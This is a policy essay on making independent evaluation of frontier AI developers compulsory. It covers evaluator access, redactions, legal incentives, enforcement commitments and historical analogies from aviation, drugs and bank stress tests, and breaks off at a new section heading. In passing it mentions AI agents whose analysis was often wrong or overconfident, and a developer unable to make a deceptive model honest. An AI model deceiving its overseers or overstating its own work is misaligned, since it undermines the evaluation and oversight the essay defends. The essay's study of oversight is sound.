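In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards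 yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company can set different terms for each assessor.

The critics are right that OpenAI's pilots fall short of the promise, though the company chose to run them. Anthropic's published terms are better, particularly on contact with staff. But either company could end its programme next year, so a mandate would have to require what the companies now provide voluntarily under these contracts.

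### From access to evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a distinction that is easy to overlook in arguments over passes and laptops. Access lets an evaluator examine a system, but it yields evidence only when the evaluator has a question, a way of choosing what to examine, enough time to examine it, and permission to show others the basis for the answer.

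Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site, over three visits, for the investigation after the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material for the time available that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of them described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access would have made this problem worse without more days or more people.

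A developer that grants access can still limit what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates and interviews with researchers for its estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out and freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers have to take the reasoning from that evidence to the conclusions partly on trust, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

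Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publicly explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. That is a serious reason, although it coincides with the company's commercial interest. He added that this study was separate from the embedded programme. The study's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so it is not a fair test of the narrower categories announced in October.

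METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on one point despite heavy redaction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A published disagreement is informative even when the evidence is missing, because the company had reason to prefer a different finding.

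A mandate could require evaluators to report the questions they set out to answer, what they requested from the developer for each one, what they received and when, and how the gaps affect their conclusions. Transluce has already promised much of this, so the requirement would add little work for a careful evaluator.

### What the law must supply when goodwill fails

The EU's Digital Services Act has useful wording on access. Article 37 requires a platform to give its auditors all relevant data, entry to its premises, and answers to oral or written questions, and forbids it from hampering or unduly influencing the audit. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching such duties. A law for frontier developers could add unreleased models and private interviews, since developers could dispute whether "relevant data" covers either.

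Private evaluators cannot compel access, so the regulator needs powers to demand documents, question staff and enter premises. The US Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry. A federal mandate should therefore include a quick procedure for getting a warrant, or a single refusal could use up the time available for the evaluation.

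The law can also discourage refusals without a raid by putting the burden of proof on the developer. An auditor who does not receive a record must then report that the developer failed to show compliance on that point. Withholding evidence would gain the developer little, and would hurt it if the evidence was favorable. The rule needs an exception for records that never existed or that the developer honestly lost, so that it does not punish bad filing as concealment.

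Redaction should apply only to what the public reads. The law should list the permitted grounds, and the developer should give a reason for each deletion within a fixed period. If the developer gives no reason in that time, the evaluator publishes. The evaluator should also have the right to explain how a deletion weakens the public case for a conclusion. Where the deletions remove most of that case, as in METR's study, the regulator could ask a second team to read the full evidence and state publicly, in one line, whether it reached the same conclusion. This would disclose no secrets, and the public would no longer have to rely on one evaluator's word.

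Evaluators also need protection, because a researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may break the developer's terms of use, lose their account, or face a claim under anti-hacking laws. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that speakers at a 2024 workshop widely agreed that such work needs legal and technical safe harbours. They noted that software security already has legal protections and reporting channels. In 2022, for example, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

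An evaluator appointed under a mandate will have permission to run the tests, so they have less to fear from hacking laws than from a lawsuit over their report. The safe harbour should cover honest mistakes, critical opinions and the handling of dangerous material for agreed tests. It should not cover leaks, knowing falsehoods or reckless treatment of secrets, because protecting these would give developers a legitimate reason to keep evaluators out.

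Employees who talk to evaluators are more exposed. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, protects certain employees of frontier developers when they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators among those recipients. A mandate that relies on employee interviews should extend the protection to what employees tell evaluators.

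### Aviation and shipping: from voluntary to compulsory audits

Two United Nations agencies began with voluntary audits and later made them mandatory. One of them, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets standards for aviation, but each country supervises its own airlines. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the United States began to assess whether foreign governments were properly supervising their airlines. It could restrict flights by airlines from countries that failed.

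ICAO started its own assessments in 1996, but it assessed only countries that asked and kept the results confidential. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended regular compulsory audits, and ICAO's assembly agreed the following year. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in January 1999 and had audited about 180 countries by the end of 2004.

While audits were voluntary, ICAO tested its checklists, trained people to use them, and showed that foreign inspectors could visit a national authority without causing a diplomatic quarrel. The inspectors also found enough weaknesses to undermine the argument that countries could be left to judge themselves. The first compulsory audits covered only crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and ICAO widened their scope from 2005. Other governments received summaries from the start of the compulsory programme,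 but most countries did not agree to let the public see results until after a conference in 2006.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which writes the treaties on shipping, followed the same route more slowly. In 2005 it adopted a voluntary scheme to audit how well governments carry out those treaties. In 2009 its assembly set a timetable for making the audits compulsory, which they became in January 2016, so governments had six years to prepare. The voluntary audits gave IMO a pool of auditors nominated by member states and experience with a written code, which it revised into the standard for the compulsory audits. A longer voluntary stage would have added less and less, because a country with failings to hide had little reason to volunteer.

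Both programmes audit governments rather than airlines or shipowners, which limits the comparison with AI. A state is bound mainly by treaties it has joined, so the agencies needed states' consent to the rules, and ICAO signed a memorandum with each country even after its audits became compulsory. By contrast, a legislature can bind companies in its territory without their consent. National authorities also have few commercial secrets to protect from one another, unlike AI developers.

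One practice that does carry over is testing procedures on real subjects during the voluntary period, while the authorities prepare a date for making them compulsory. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI could serve this purpose if the participants recorded the hours spent, the requests refused and the disputes that arose. At present each evaluator publishes what its contract allows, and no regulator collects the lessons. The American assessments may also show that a country is more willing to invite one inspector if it expects a less friendly one otherwise.

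### Where developers stand

Developers' public positions have changed considerably in two years. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits of the largest models, among many other duties. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. The governor vetoed the bill.

In June 2026, OpenAI called for compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may deploy them, according to CSO Online (2026). In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the third-party audits in the FRONTIER Act, which CBS News described as the company's first support for such a federal mandate. This position is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 objection to state rules. OpenAI also accepts examination more readily than the power to stop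 a release, which is the part of a mandate that would burden a developer most.

Meta has been warier of rules that carry legal duties. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the underlying law. But fourteen months later it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump announced with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia in September 2026. NPR reported that the companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Desai adds that an independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the six companies had agreed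 to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The January deadline makes the promise easier to check, since each company will either have an auditor by then or not. But the Accord mainly signals that the signatories accept outside evaluation as legitimate, and it gives much less indication of how far they will cooperate.

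Some objections come from officials. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. He complained that a safety-minded company would use regulation to hold back its competitors.

### What a mandate can offer in return

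Legislators can make evaluation more attractive to developers. A single federal requirement would spare developers from preparing for a different audit in every state. Governments can choose to buy only from companies that have been evaluated, and insurers can charge those companies less. These incentives work best on developers that need the contracts or the insurance, and the richest developers may need neither.

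Protection from lawsuits is the most valuable inducement and the easiest to get wrong. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a $5 billion case over harm from a model, its expected loss is $50 million a year. An audit that let it win half the cases it would otherwise lose would be worth $25 million a year, more than five times the cost of two evaluations at the earlier estimate of $2.3 million each, so developers would need little persuading. But a developer would also pay a lot for an auditor likely to provide the protection, and people harmed by a model that passed a bad audit might get no compensation.

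The legal benefit can vary in strength. Complete immunity would end the case as soon as the developer produced a certificate. A presumption that the developer took reasonable care would let the injured person try to disprove it. The weakest version would let a court weigh the audit alongside the other evidence. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified systems a defence against some injury claims. The enacted law takes the weakest approach, which seems right while behavioural tests and judgements of total risk remain immature.

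However strong the benefit is, it should apply only if the developer gave the auditor full access and the harm falls within the audit's scope. For example, a clean cybersecurity audit should be irrelevant to a lawsuit about biological weapons. The benefit should also not depend on a favourable verdict, because that would encourage auditors to soften their reports.

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers companies an incentive that does not affect victims' claims. Since 1995 it has reduced or waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that discover a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and correct it. The agency can still recover what they gained by breaking the rules. An AI regulator could make a similar offer to developers that report a problem before the evaluator finds it. This would address developers' fear that opening their files only supplies evidence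 for a penalty.

### Acceptance, capture and the 1962 drug amendments

Any inducement raises the suspicion that the industry is getting the rules it wants in return for its acceptance. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. An evaluation mandate could favor the largest developers in this way even if nobody intended it to. They can easily afford two evaluations a year, but the same two would take 9% of the budget of a developer that spends $50 million.

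Those who favour working with developers reply that rules will otherwise be poorly informed, because developers know where the evidence is. They add that a hostile company can tie up a small regulator for years. Both sides tend to treat the industry's attitude as a sign of whether the rules are good. American drug regulation is a useful test of this assumption, because the industry fought its central rule and Congress imposed it anyway.

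From 1938, American drug companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and they could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period. Senator Estes Kefauver proposed much stricter rules, but by June 1962 manufacturers and their allies in the Senate had greatly weakened his bill. In July the press reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress then passed a stronger bill without opposition, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

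The amendments required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective, and companies could no longer sell a drug until the FDA approved it. The law also expanded inspectors' access to factories. Companies still ran the trials and held the results, much as AI developers hold theirs, but a company that withheld the evidence could not sell its drug. Companies therefore cooperated even though they had not consented to the law's rules.

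Resistance still caused long delays. The FDA did not issue a detailed regulation defining a well-controlled study until 1970, after manufacturers had begun to challenge its decisions in court, and the Supreme Court upheld its approach only in 1973. The FDA also had to review drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, with help from expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third. The industry had been too confident in its products, and patients had waited up to twenty-two years after the law to learn which ones did not work.

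The regime may also have favoured large companies, even though the industry had opposed it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments, which he concluded did consumers more harm than good. Others disputed how much of the fall the law had caused, since the number of new drugs also dropped in other countries. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that research productivity fell sharply at smaller companies. The largest companies also lost some productivity, but the sales they gained from reduced competition outweighed the loss.

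Established companies' support for or opposition to a rule therefore does not prove whether it will entrench them. Legislators learn more by calculating what each clause would cost a new entrant. Exempting small companies removes much of the danger of capture, as long as the exemption does not cover a small company with a very dangerous model. Publishing the changes that developers request, along with the regulator's reasons for accepting them, makes any remaining capture easier to detect.

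In the 1962 law, Congress could also demand proof that drug companies were able to produce, because researchers had been running controlled trials since the 1940s. An AI mandate would lack this advantage, because no developer can yet prove that its model will behave well in use. A law that made sales depend on such proof would either stop all releases or lead regulators to accept something weaker. A mandate can already place the burden of proof on developers for documents, security and demonstrated capabilities. It would depend most on their goodwill for behaviour and total risk, where evaluators still need developers' help to work out what the proof would look like.

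## Committing in advance to act on the results

An independent evaluator with full access can still write a report that changes nothing if nobody acts on a bad finding. Officials find it much easier to promise action before they see the result than to take it afterwards.

### Why a sensible regulator may back down

Suppose a regulator announces in 2027 that it will block any model that fails its evaluation, and sincerely intends to do so. By 2029, a failing model may be running in hospitals, and its developer may employ thousands of voters. Blocking the model would then look much harder than it did in 2027. A developer that foresees this in 2027 has little reason to spend money on passing.

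Economists call the problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that it arises even when officials want only what is best for the public and understand exactly what their policies do. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, its best choice is then to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone can copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

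The algebra is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ the decisions that people make in those periods, and S the welfare of the public. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. An official who waits until the second period takes x₁ as fixed and chooses the π₂ at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

An official who could fix π₂ in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

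(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how the expected policy changes people's earlier decisions, and what those changes are worth. The official who waits leaves it out because those decisions have already been made.

A regulator can get a better result by giving up the option to release models without safeguards. In a hypothetical case, a developer can spend $200 million on safeguards early in training but cannot add them later. The finished model would bring the public $3 billion in benefits, but without safeguards it would also cause $1 billion in expected harm. If the developer skips the safeguards, the regulator can release the model for a net benefit of $2 billion or block it for a net benefit of zero. A regulator free to choose will release it, so the developer skips the safeguards and saves $200 million. If the law forces the regulator to block models without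 safeguards, the developer builds the safeguards and the net benefit is $2.8 billion.

That conclusion depends on the quality of the test, because a binding rule attached to an unreliable test can be worse than no rule. If the test wrongly fails a well-protected model with probability *f*, and the regulator must then block the model, the expected net benefit falls to 2.8 − 3*f* billion dollars. This is less than the $2 billion available without any commitment once *f* exceeds about 27%.

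Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice when an official departed from them, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for instance, that Congress could pass economic rules that took effect only after two years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, credits this work with turning economists' attention from single decisions to the design of institutions, and traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to it.

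An AI regulator probably needs legal commitments even more than a central bank does. A central bank sets interest rates several times a year, so it can build a reputation for keeping its word. A regulator with ten frontier developers may face a serious failure only once in several years, so developers will have little past conduct to judge it by.

### What a penalty has to exceed

A developer that thinks only about money will break a rule if doing so pays. A penalty deters it only when

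probability of enforcement × penalty > gain from non-compliance.

The Illinois General Assembly capped penalties under its frontier AI act at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with the amount depending on severity. If a repeat offender has an even chance of paying the maximum, its expected penalty is $1.5 million, which doesn't deter violations that gain it more than that. A company at the law's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. At the same odds, the expected penalty for a first violation is $500,000, or about nine hours of that company's revenue.

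The probability of one half is an assumption, and may be too high. The state's Attorney General has to learn of the violation, decide to sue, and win. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%.

The calculation is only illustrative, because it leaves out pressures that may matter more than the fine. The company may lose customers and its best researchers. The act creates no new right for private citizens to sue, but it preserves existing ones, so an injured person could use a bad audit as evidence. The act also doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court treated 50 skipped tests as 50 violations, the cap would total $148 million. The calculation also leaves out factors that weaken the penalty, since a court may award less than the maximum, and may do so years after the developer has benefited.

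A legislature can strengthen deterrence by raising either the penalty or the probability of enforcement. To deter a violation that would gain a developer $100 million, the penalty must exceed $200 million if the chance of enforcement is one half, or $1 billion if it is one tenth. But officials may hesitate to impose a penalty that could ruin a company, so the probability may fall as the penalty rises. A $500 million fine that a developer is 5% likely to pay has a lower expected cost ($25 million) than a $50 million fine that it is 90% likely to pay ($45 million).

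### Two bank stress tests

Bank supervisors have faced the problem of publishing a bad result about an institution too important to close. In early 2009, investors doubted that large American banks could survive a deeper recession. Federal regulators examined the 19 largest, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets, to estimate their losses if the economy did worse than forecasters expected. Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in a conference speech, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, that more than 150 examiners and analysts worked on this for ten weeks, correcting the banks' own estimates and checking them against independent models.

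They concluded that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years and that 10 of the 19 needed more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Those 10 needed $185 billion in total and had already raised or arranged all but $75 billion. Each had 30 days to produce a plan and six months to carry it out. The Treasury had promised public capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately, so a bank with a bad result would not necessarily collapse.

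On the day of the November deadline, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten had enough capital. They had mostly sold new shares, converted one kind of share into another, or sold businesses. The tenth, a car-finance company called GMAC, was negotiating for public money.

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) coordinated the European Union's own test of 91 banks and published the results in July 2010. Its *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reported that only seven banks would fall below the benchmark in the worst scenario, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. CEBS left the response to national authorities, and the banks were to carry out their plans within "an agreed period of time".

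Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the EU's stress test, but four months later they were waiting for a rescue by the EU and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

| | United States, 2009 | European Union, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks that fell short | 10 (53%) | 7 (8%) |
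| Capital still to raise | $75 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Deadline | 30 days to plan, six months to act | Agreed with each national supervisor |
| Public capital | One Treasury promise to all 19 | Separate national arrangements |
| Later result | Nine of ten met the requirement on time | Two Irish banks that had passed needed rescue |

The promise of capital plausibly helped the American supervisors to be candid. Publishing a weak bank's result can frighten away its investors, so supervisors usually keep results secret. The ECB's *Stress-Testing Banks in a Crisis* (2010) explains that supervisors in both exercises relied on backstops (arrangements to support banks that fell short) to be able to publish.

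However, the ECB's account also reports backstops in every relevant EU country, not just in the United States, which complicates the contrast. The BIS's *EU bank stress tests* (2010) reports only that some countries had backstops in place beforehand and others had announced that money was available if needed. The main difference may have been how strong the promises were, rather than whether they existed. Ireland's government needed a rescue itself by November 2010, so its promise of capital was less reliable than the US Treasury's.

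The European test was also easier. It did not reduce the value of the government bonds that banks planned to hold for the long term, which were the vast majority of their government bonds, and it did not test whether banks could run out of cash. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) adds that national supervisors defined the benchmark inconsistently and that critics thought it too easy to pass. These faults more directly explain why the Irish banks passed than any weakness in the backstops does. CEBS's limited authority also mattered. According to *Banking's Final Exam*, it had few staff, limited power to challenge banks' data and no power to compel a bank to raise capital.

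The Americans were also lucky. Euromoney's *European banking stress test fails to reassure* notes that investors had sold so many American bank shares that they were eager to buy again, just as banks' earnings were recovering. The European test did not fail immediately, as European banks' share prices rose 2% on the first trading day after the results.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much the promised capital achieved. But they suggest that a backstop makes it easier to publish an honest bad result, and that it can't make up for a lenient test. Supervisors without a believable backstop may even prefer a lenient test, though nobody has shown that this happened in Europe.

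The AI equivalent of public capital is a way to protect the people who depend on a model while its developer repairs it. The regulator could require developers to keep the previous version available, and require hospitals and other essential users to have a second supplier. The regulator could then restrict a failing model more easily, and developers would know it. However, a bank that is short of capital can close the gap with money, while a developer may not know how to make a deceptive model honest in six months, however much it spends. An AI regulator therefore has to decide in advance what happens if a developer tries to fix a problem and fails.

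### What follows a bad finding today

The American state laws mostly rely on publicity and modest fines. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the Illinois act, the only one of the three that requires an audit, with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, while New York's maximums match those in Illinois.

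Under the Illinois law, an auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and recommend improvements. The developer must publish the report but does not have to adopt the recommendations, pause the model or withdraw it. The Attorney General can sue if the auditor finds that the developer broke its own safety framework, because that is a violation, but may have no grounds to sue if the auditor finds only weak internal controls.

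Under the federal FRONTIER Act, officials could suspend a model only in an emergency. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wants officials to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Without such tools, an official who learns of a serious but not yet urgent problem must either wait or stretch the meaning of "imminent".

European law attaches stronger consequences to evaluations. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform whose audit opinion is not fully positive has one month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe any alternative. The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to hire an outside auditor, but it lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer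 to reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If it had a 50% chance of paying that amount, the fine would deter violations that would gain it up to €300 million.

Companies can promise more drastic action in their own safety frameworks than any of these laws requires, but they can also change those promises. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In early 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment, arguing that pausing would achieve little while competitors carried on. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its requirements, under stated conditions, if a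 competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies may have been sincere when they made their original promises, but competition made the promises harder to keep, much as in Kydland and Prescott's examples.

| Source of the consequence | What can follow a bad finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Publication; a lawsuit if the finding reveals a violation | No duty to repair, pause or withdraw |
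| California and New York laws | A lawsuit if the state learns of a violation | No compulsory audit to reveal one |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Suspension of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Few tools for less urgent problems |
| EU Digital Services Act | A response to each recommendation within a month; fines | The platform may reject recommendations |
| EU AI Act | Required repairs, restriction, withdrawal; fines | The Commission chooses whether to act |
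| Company safety frameworks | Whatever the company has promised, up to a pause | The company can rewrite the promise |

Stein and colleagues recommend that developers decide before an audit how they will respond to specific results, using quantified scales. For example, a developer might promise to release a model only to vetted customers if it completes more than 20% of a set of simulated attacks. If the model then completes 35%, the developer will find it difficult to argue that this rate is acceptable for a wider release.

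A law can make such promises harder to abandon. Illinois lets developers rewrite their frameworks, so a developer that expects to fail an evaluation could weaken its framework first. The legislature could require six months' notice before a weaker version takes effect, while letting stronger versions take effect at once. This would apply Kydland and Prescott's idea of a delay to companies' promises. The regulator would need the power to waive the delay in case a developer discovers that one of its own rules is dangerous.

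### What to settle before the first result

Stein and colleagues also urge regulators to connect audit results to disclosure and enforcement. This requires several decisions, which are far easier to make before anyone knows which company will fail an audit first.

| Decision | What to put in writing | Wording that leaves room to back down |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which finding leads to which action | "Appropriate measures" |
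| Who decides | One named official, with a substitute for conflicts of interest | "In consultation with" several agencies |
| Deadlines | Days allowed for a reply, a decision and a repair | "Without undue delay" |
| Publication | The finding, the decision and the reasons, by a fixed date | "Where the public interest requires" |
| Appeal | Who hears it, on what grounds, how quickly, and what happens meanwhile | A right to appeal with no time limit |
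| Support | A protected budget, a fixed term of office and help in court | "Subject to available resources" |

Officials need deadlines as much as developers do, because a regulator under pressure can back down by never deciding. The law can prevent this by making the listed consequence take effect automatically if the official has not decided within 30 days, so that anyone who wants to spare the company has to do so openly.

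The evaluator should not choose the consequence. Evaluators who only report facts can partly avoid the pressure they would face if they had to order a suspension. An official with legal protection and a public mandate is also better placed to weigh a model's danger against its usefulness.

Suspending every restriction during an appeal would let a rich company delay compliance for two years, but keeping every restriction in force could cost a company billions of dollars because of a mistaken finding. A reasonable compromise is to keep a restriction in force during the appeal only where an evaluator has demonstrated a serious danger, require a first ruling within two or three weeks, and postpone fines until the final judgment.

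Support for the regulator is the easiest commitment to neglect, because a new regulator usually has many supporters. The Illinois act passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Those votes were easy for legislators because no company had yet failed an audit. Legislators may be less united when the Attorney General sues a large employer. The act partly protects the regulator's budget by requiring large developers to pay fees that cover the cost of administering the act. The legislature could still cut staff or repeal the law, but it would have to do so publicly.

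An elected government will sometimes have good reasons to overrule its regulator, and a law that forbids this may not survive its first crisis. In Canada, the finance minister has been able to overrule the central bank's monetary policy since 1967, but only through a written, specific and published directive. No minister has used the power. An AI law could likewise let a minister lift a restriction for 60 days by publishing an order with reasons. A determined minister could still overrule the regulator, but couldn't do so privately and without a record.

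### Would fixed consequences encourage concealment?

Severe, automatic consequences could make evaluations less honest. Developers may avoid looking for problems if finding one means losing a product. Auditors may not report a failure if they know it will shut down the company. This concern is realistic, since auditors in Gujarat often reported readings just under the legal limit.

A developer could save money by not looking for flaws in its model. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. A thorough test would certainly find the flaw, and the law would then require a suspension costing $1 billion, so the expected cost of testing is $100 million. If the developer doesn't test, outsiders have a 30% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, so the expected cost is only $30 million. If the law reduced the cost to $200 million for a flaw that the developer reported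 itself, the expected cost of testing would fall to $20 million, which is less than the expected cost of not testing.

More generally, if outsiders find a flaw with probability *q*, the developer must lose less by reporting it than *q* times what it would lose if an outsider found it. Better outside evaluation raises *q*, so the regulator can offer smaller discounts for self-reporting. The calculation omits the cost of the test. It also omits the harm the flaw might do to the developer, and that harm is a reason to look for the flaw anyway.

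Consequences fixed in advance can range from mild to severe. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a rule can set different responses to different circumstances, as long as officials choose them in advance. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the best-known case for graduated enforcement, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures if it fails, and that persuasion works better when companies know the harsher measures exist. A frontier AI regulator could publish a scale like this one.

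| Finding | Automatic first step | If the developer does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing record or late document | Correction within 30 days | A fine that grows each week |
| Broken safety promise, with no sign of immediate danger | Published repair plan within 30 days and a recheck within 90 | A larger fine and no new model releases |
| Worrying behaviour that a second team has not reproduced | Further tests within 30 days | Limits on use until the tests are complete |
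| Demonstrated dangerous ability without the promised safeguard | No wider release until an evaluator confirms the safeguard | Suspension |
| Concealment or tampering with evidence | Immediate second evaluation and the maximum fine | Suspension and referral to prosecutors |

Concealing a problem must carry a heavier penalty than the problem itself, or developers will risk hiding it. The scale also sets milder responses for uncertain findings about behaviour than for demonstrated abilities, because a false alarm is more likely. In the earlier example, a test that wrongly failed 30% of safe models could justify another month of testing but not an automatic block.

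The weakness of graduated responses is that an official can decide at every step that one more warning would be fairer, and a developer can expect a long series of warnings. The first step and the date of the next one should therefore be automatic. Officials can still depart from the scale, provided that they publish their reasons before the deadline.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of frontier AI begin mainly with broad principles and close oversight, then write more specific rules as they learn. This advice is persuasive for safety practices, which are changing quickly, even though specific rules are easier to enforce. It is less persuasive for the procedure after a finding, because a legislature can require an official to respond to a failed evaluation within 30 days without knowing what next year's safeguards will look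 like. It can leave the meaning of "adequate safeguards" to expert judgement and still fix who must act, by when, and what happens if they don't.

A regulator can test whether its commitments are credible by rehearsing its response to a bad result. It can write a fictional report concluding that the largest developer's most popular model lacks a promised safeguard, and have colleagues play the company's lawyers and a worried minister. If officials cannot issue the required order by the deadline in a rehearsal, they are unlikely to manage it in a real case. The regulator can also ask several developers' lawyers what they would expect to happen after such a report. If they answer that it would depend on who was in office, the developers do not yet believe that the regulator will keep its commitments.

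## Choosing when and in what order to launch

A regulator that has rehearsed its response to a bad result still needs a start date for the duty. Legislators usually have to choose that date before they know when the methods, evaluators and criteria will be ready. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls the choice between acting too early and acting too late an evidence dilemma. How the duty starts also determines who can delay it, and some of those people would gain a lot from delay.

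### Four ways to start a duty

A fixed date is the simplest way to start. Developers can plan for it, and evaluators can hire people with some confidence that the work will come. But the mandate then takes effect on that date even if nothing else is ready.

Companies that have not prepared for a fixed start date gain if it is postponed. Suppose a company can save $5 million by not preparing but will lose $20 million if the duty starts on time. It should gamble on a postponement if it thinks one is more than 75% likely. Each company that gambles makes a postponement more likely, because a legislature will not put most of an industry in breach of the law at once. If the date is postponed, the companies that did prepare have spent the money early for nothing.

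A legislature can instead tie the start to a condition, such as the publication of standards or the licensing of five evaluators, so that the duty doesn't begin before anyone can carry it out. But the people who control the condition then control the date, and they may include the developers' own engineers, who often sit on the committees that write technical standards. A regulator that falls behind also benefits, because its lateness postpones the day anyone can blame it. Each added condition makes delay more likely. If a duty needs six documents, and each independently has a 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all six are on time is 53%.

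Starting in stages lets evaluators learn on a few cases before they face many. A legislature can begin with the largest companies, which are best able to absorb early mistakes. The smaller companies in later stages then gain from every postponement and have years to organise for one. A legislature can also begin with the easiest kind of evaluation, for example by requiring audits of documents before tests of behaviour. Delaying the tests then mostly helps developers whose documents would hold up better than their models under evaluation.

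In a pilot, volunteers go through the evaluation for a limited time before it becomes mandatory. The regulator learns how many hours the work takes and which wording in the rules causes disputes. Volunteers gain some influence over the final rules, while other companies have more time before they must comply. Without a set date for becoming compulsory, a pilot could go on indefinitely, since ministers may be tempted to present it as action and then extend it. The International Maritime Organization's voluntary audits became compulsory on a timetable that governments had agreed six years in advance.

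### The EU's high-risk duties

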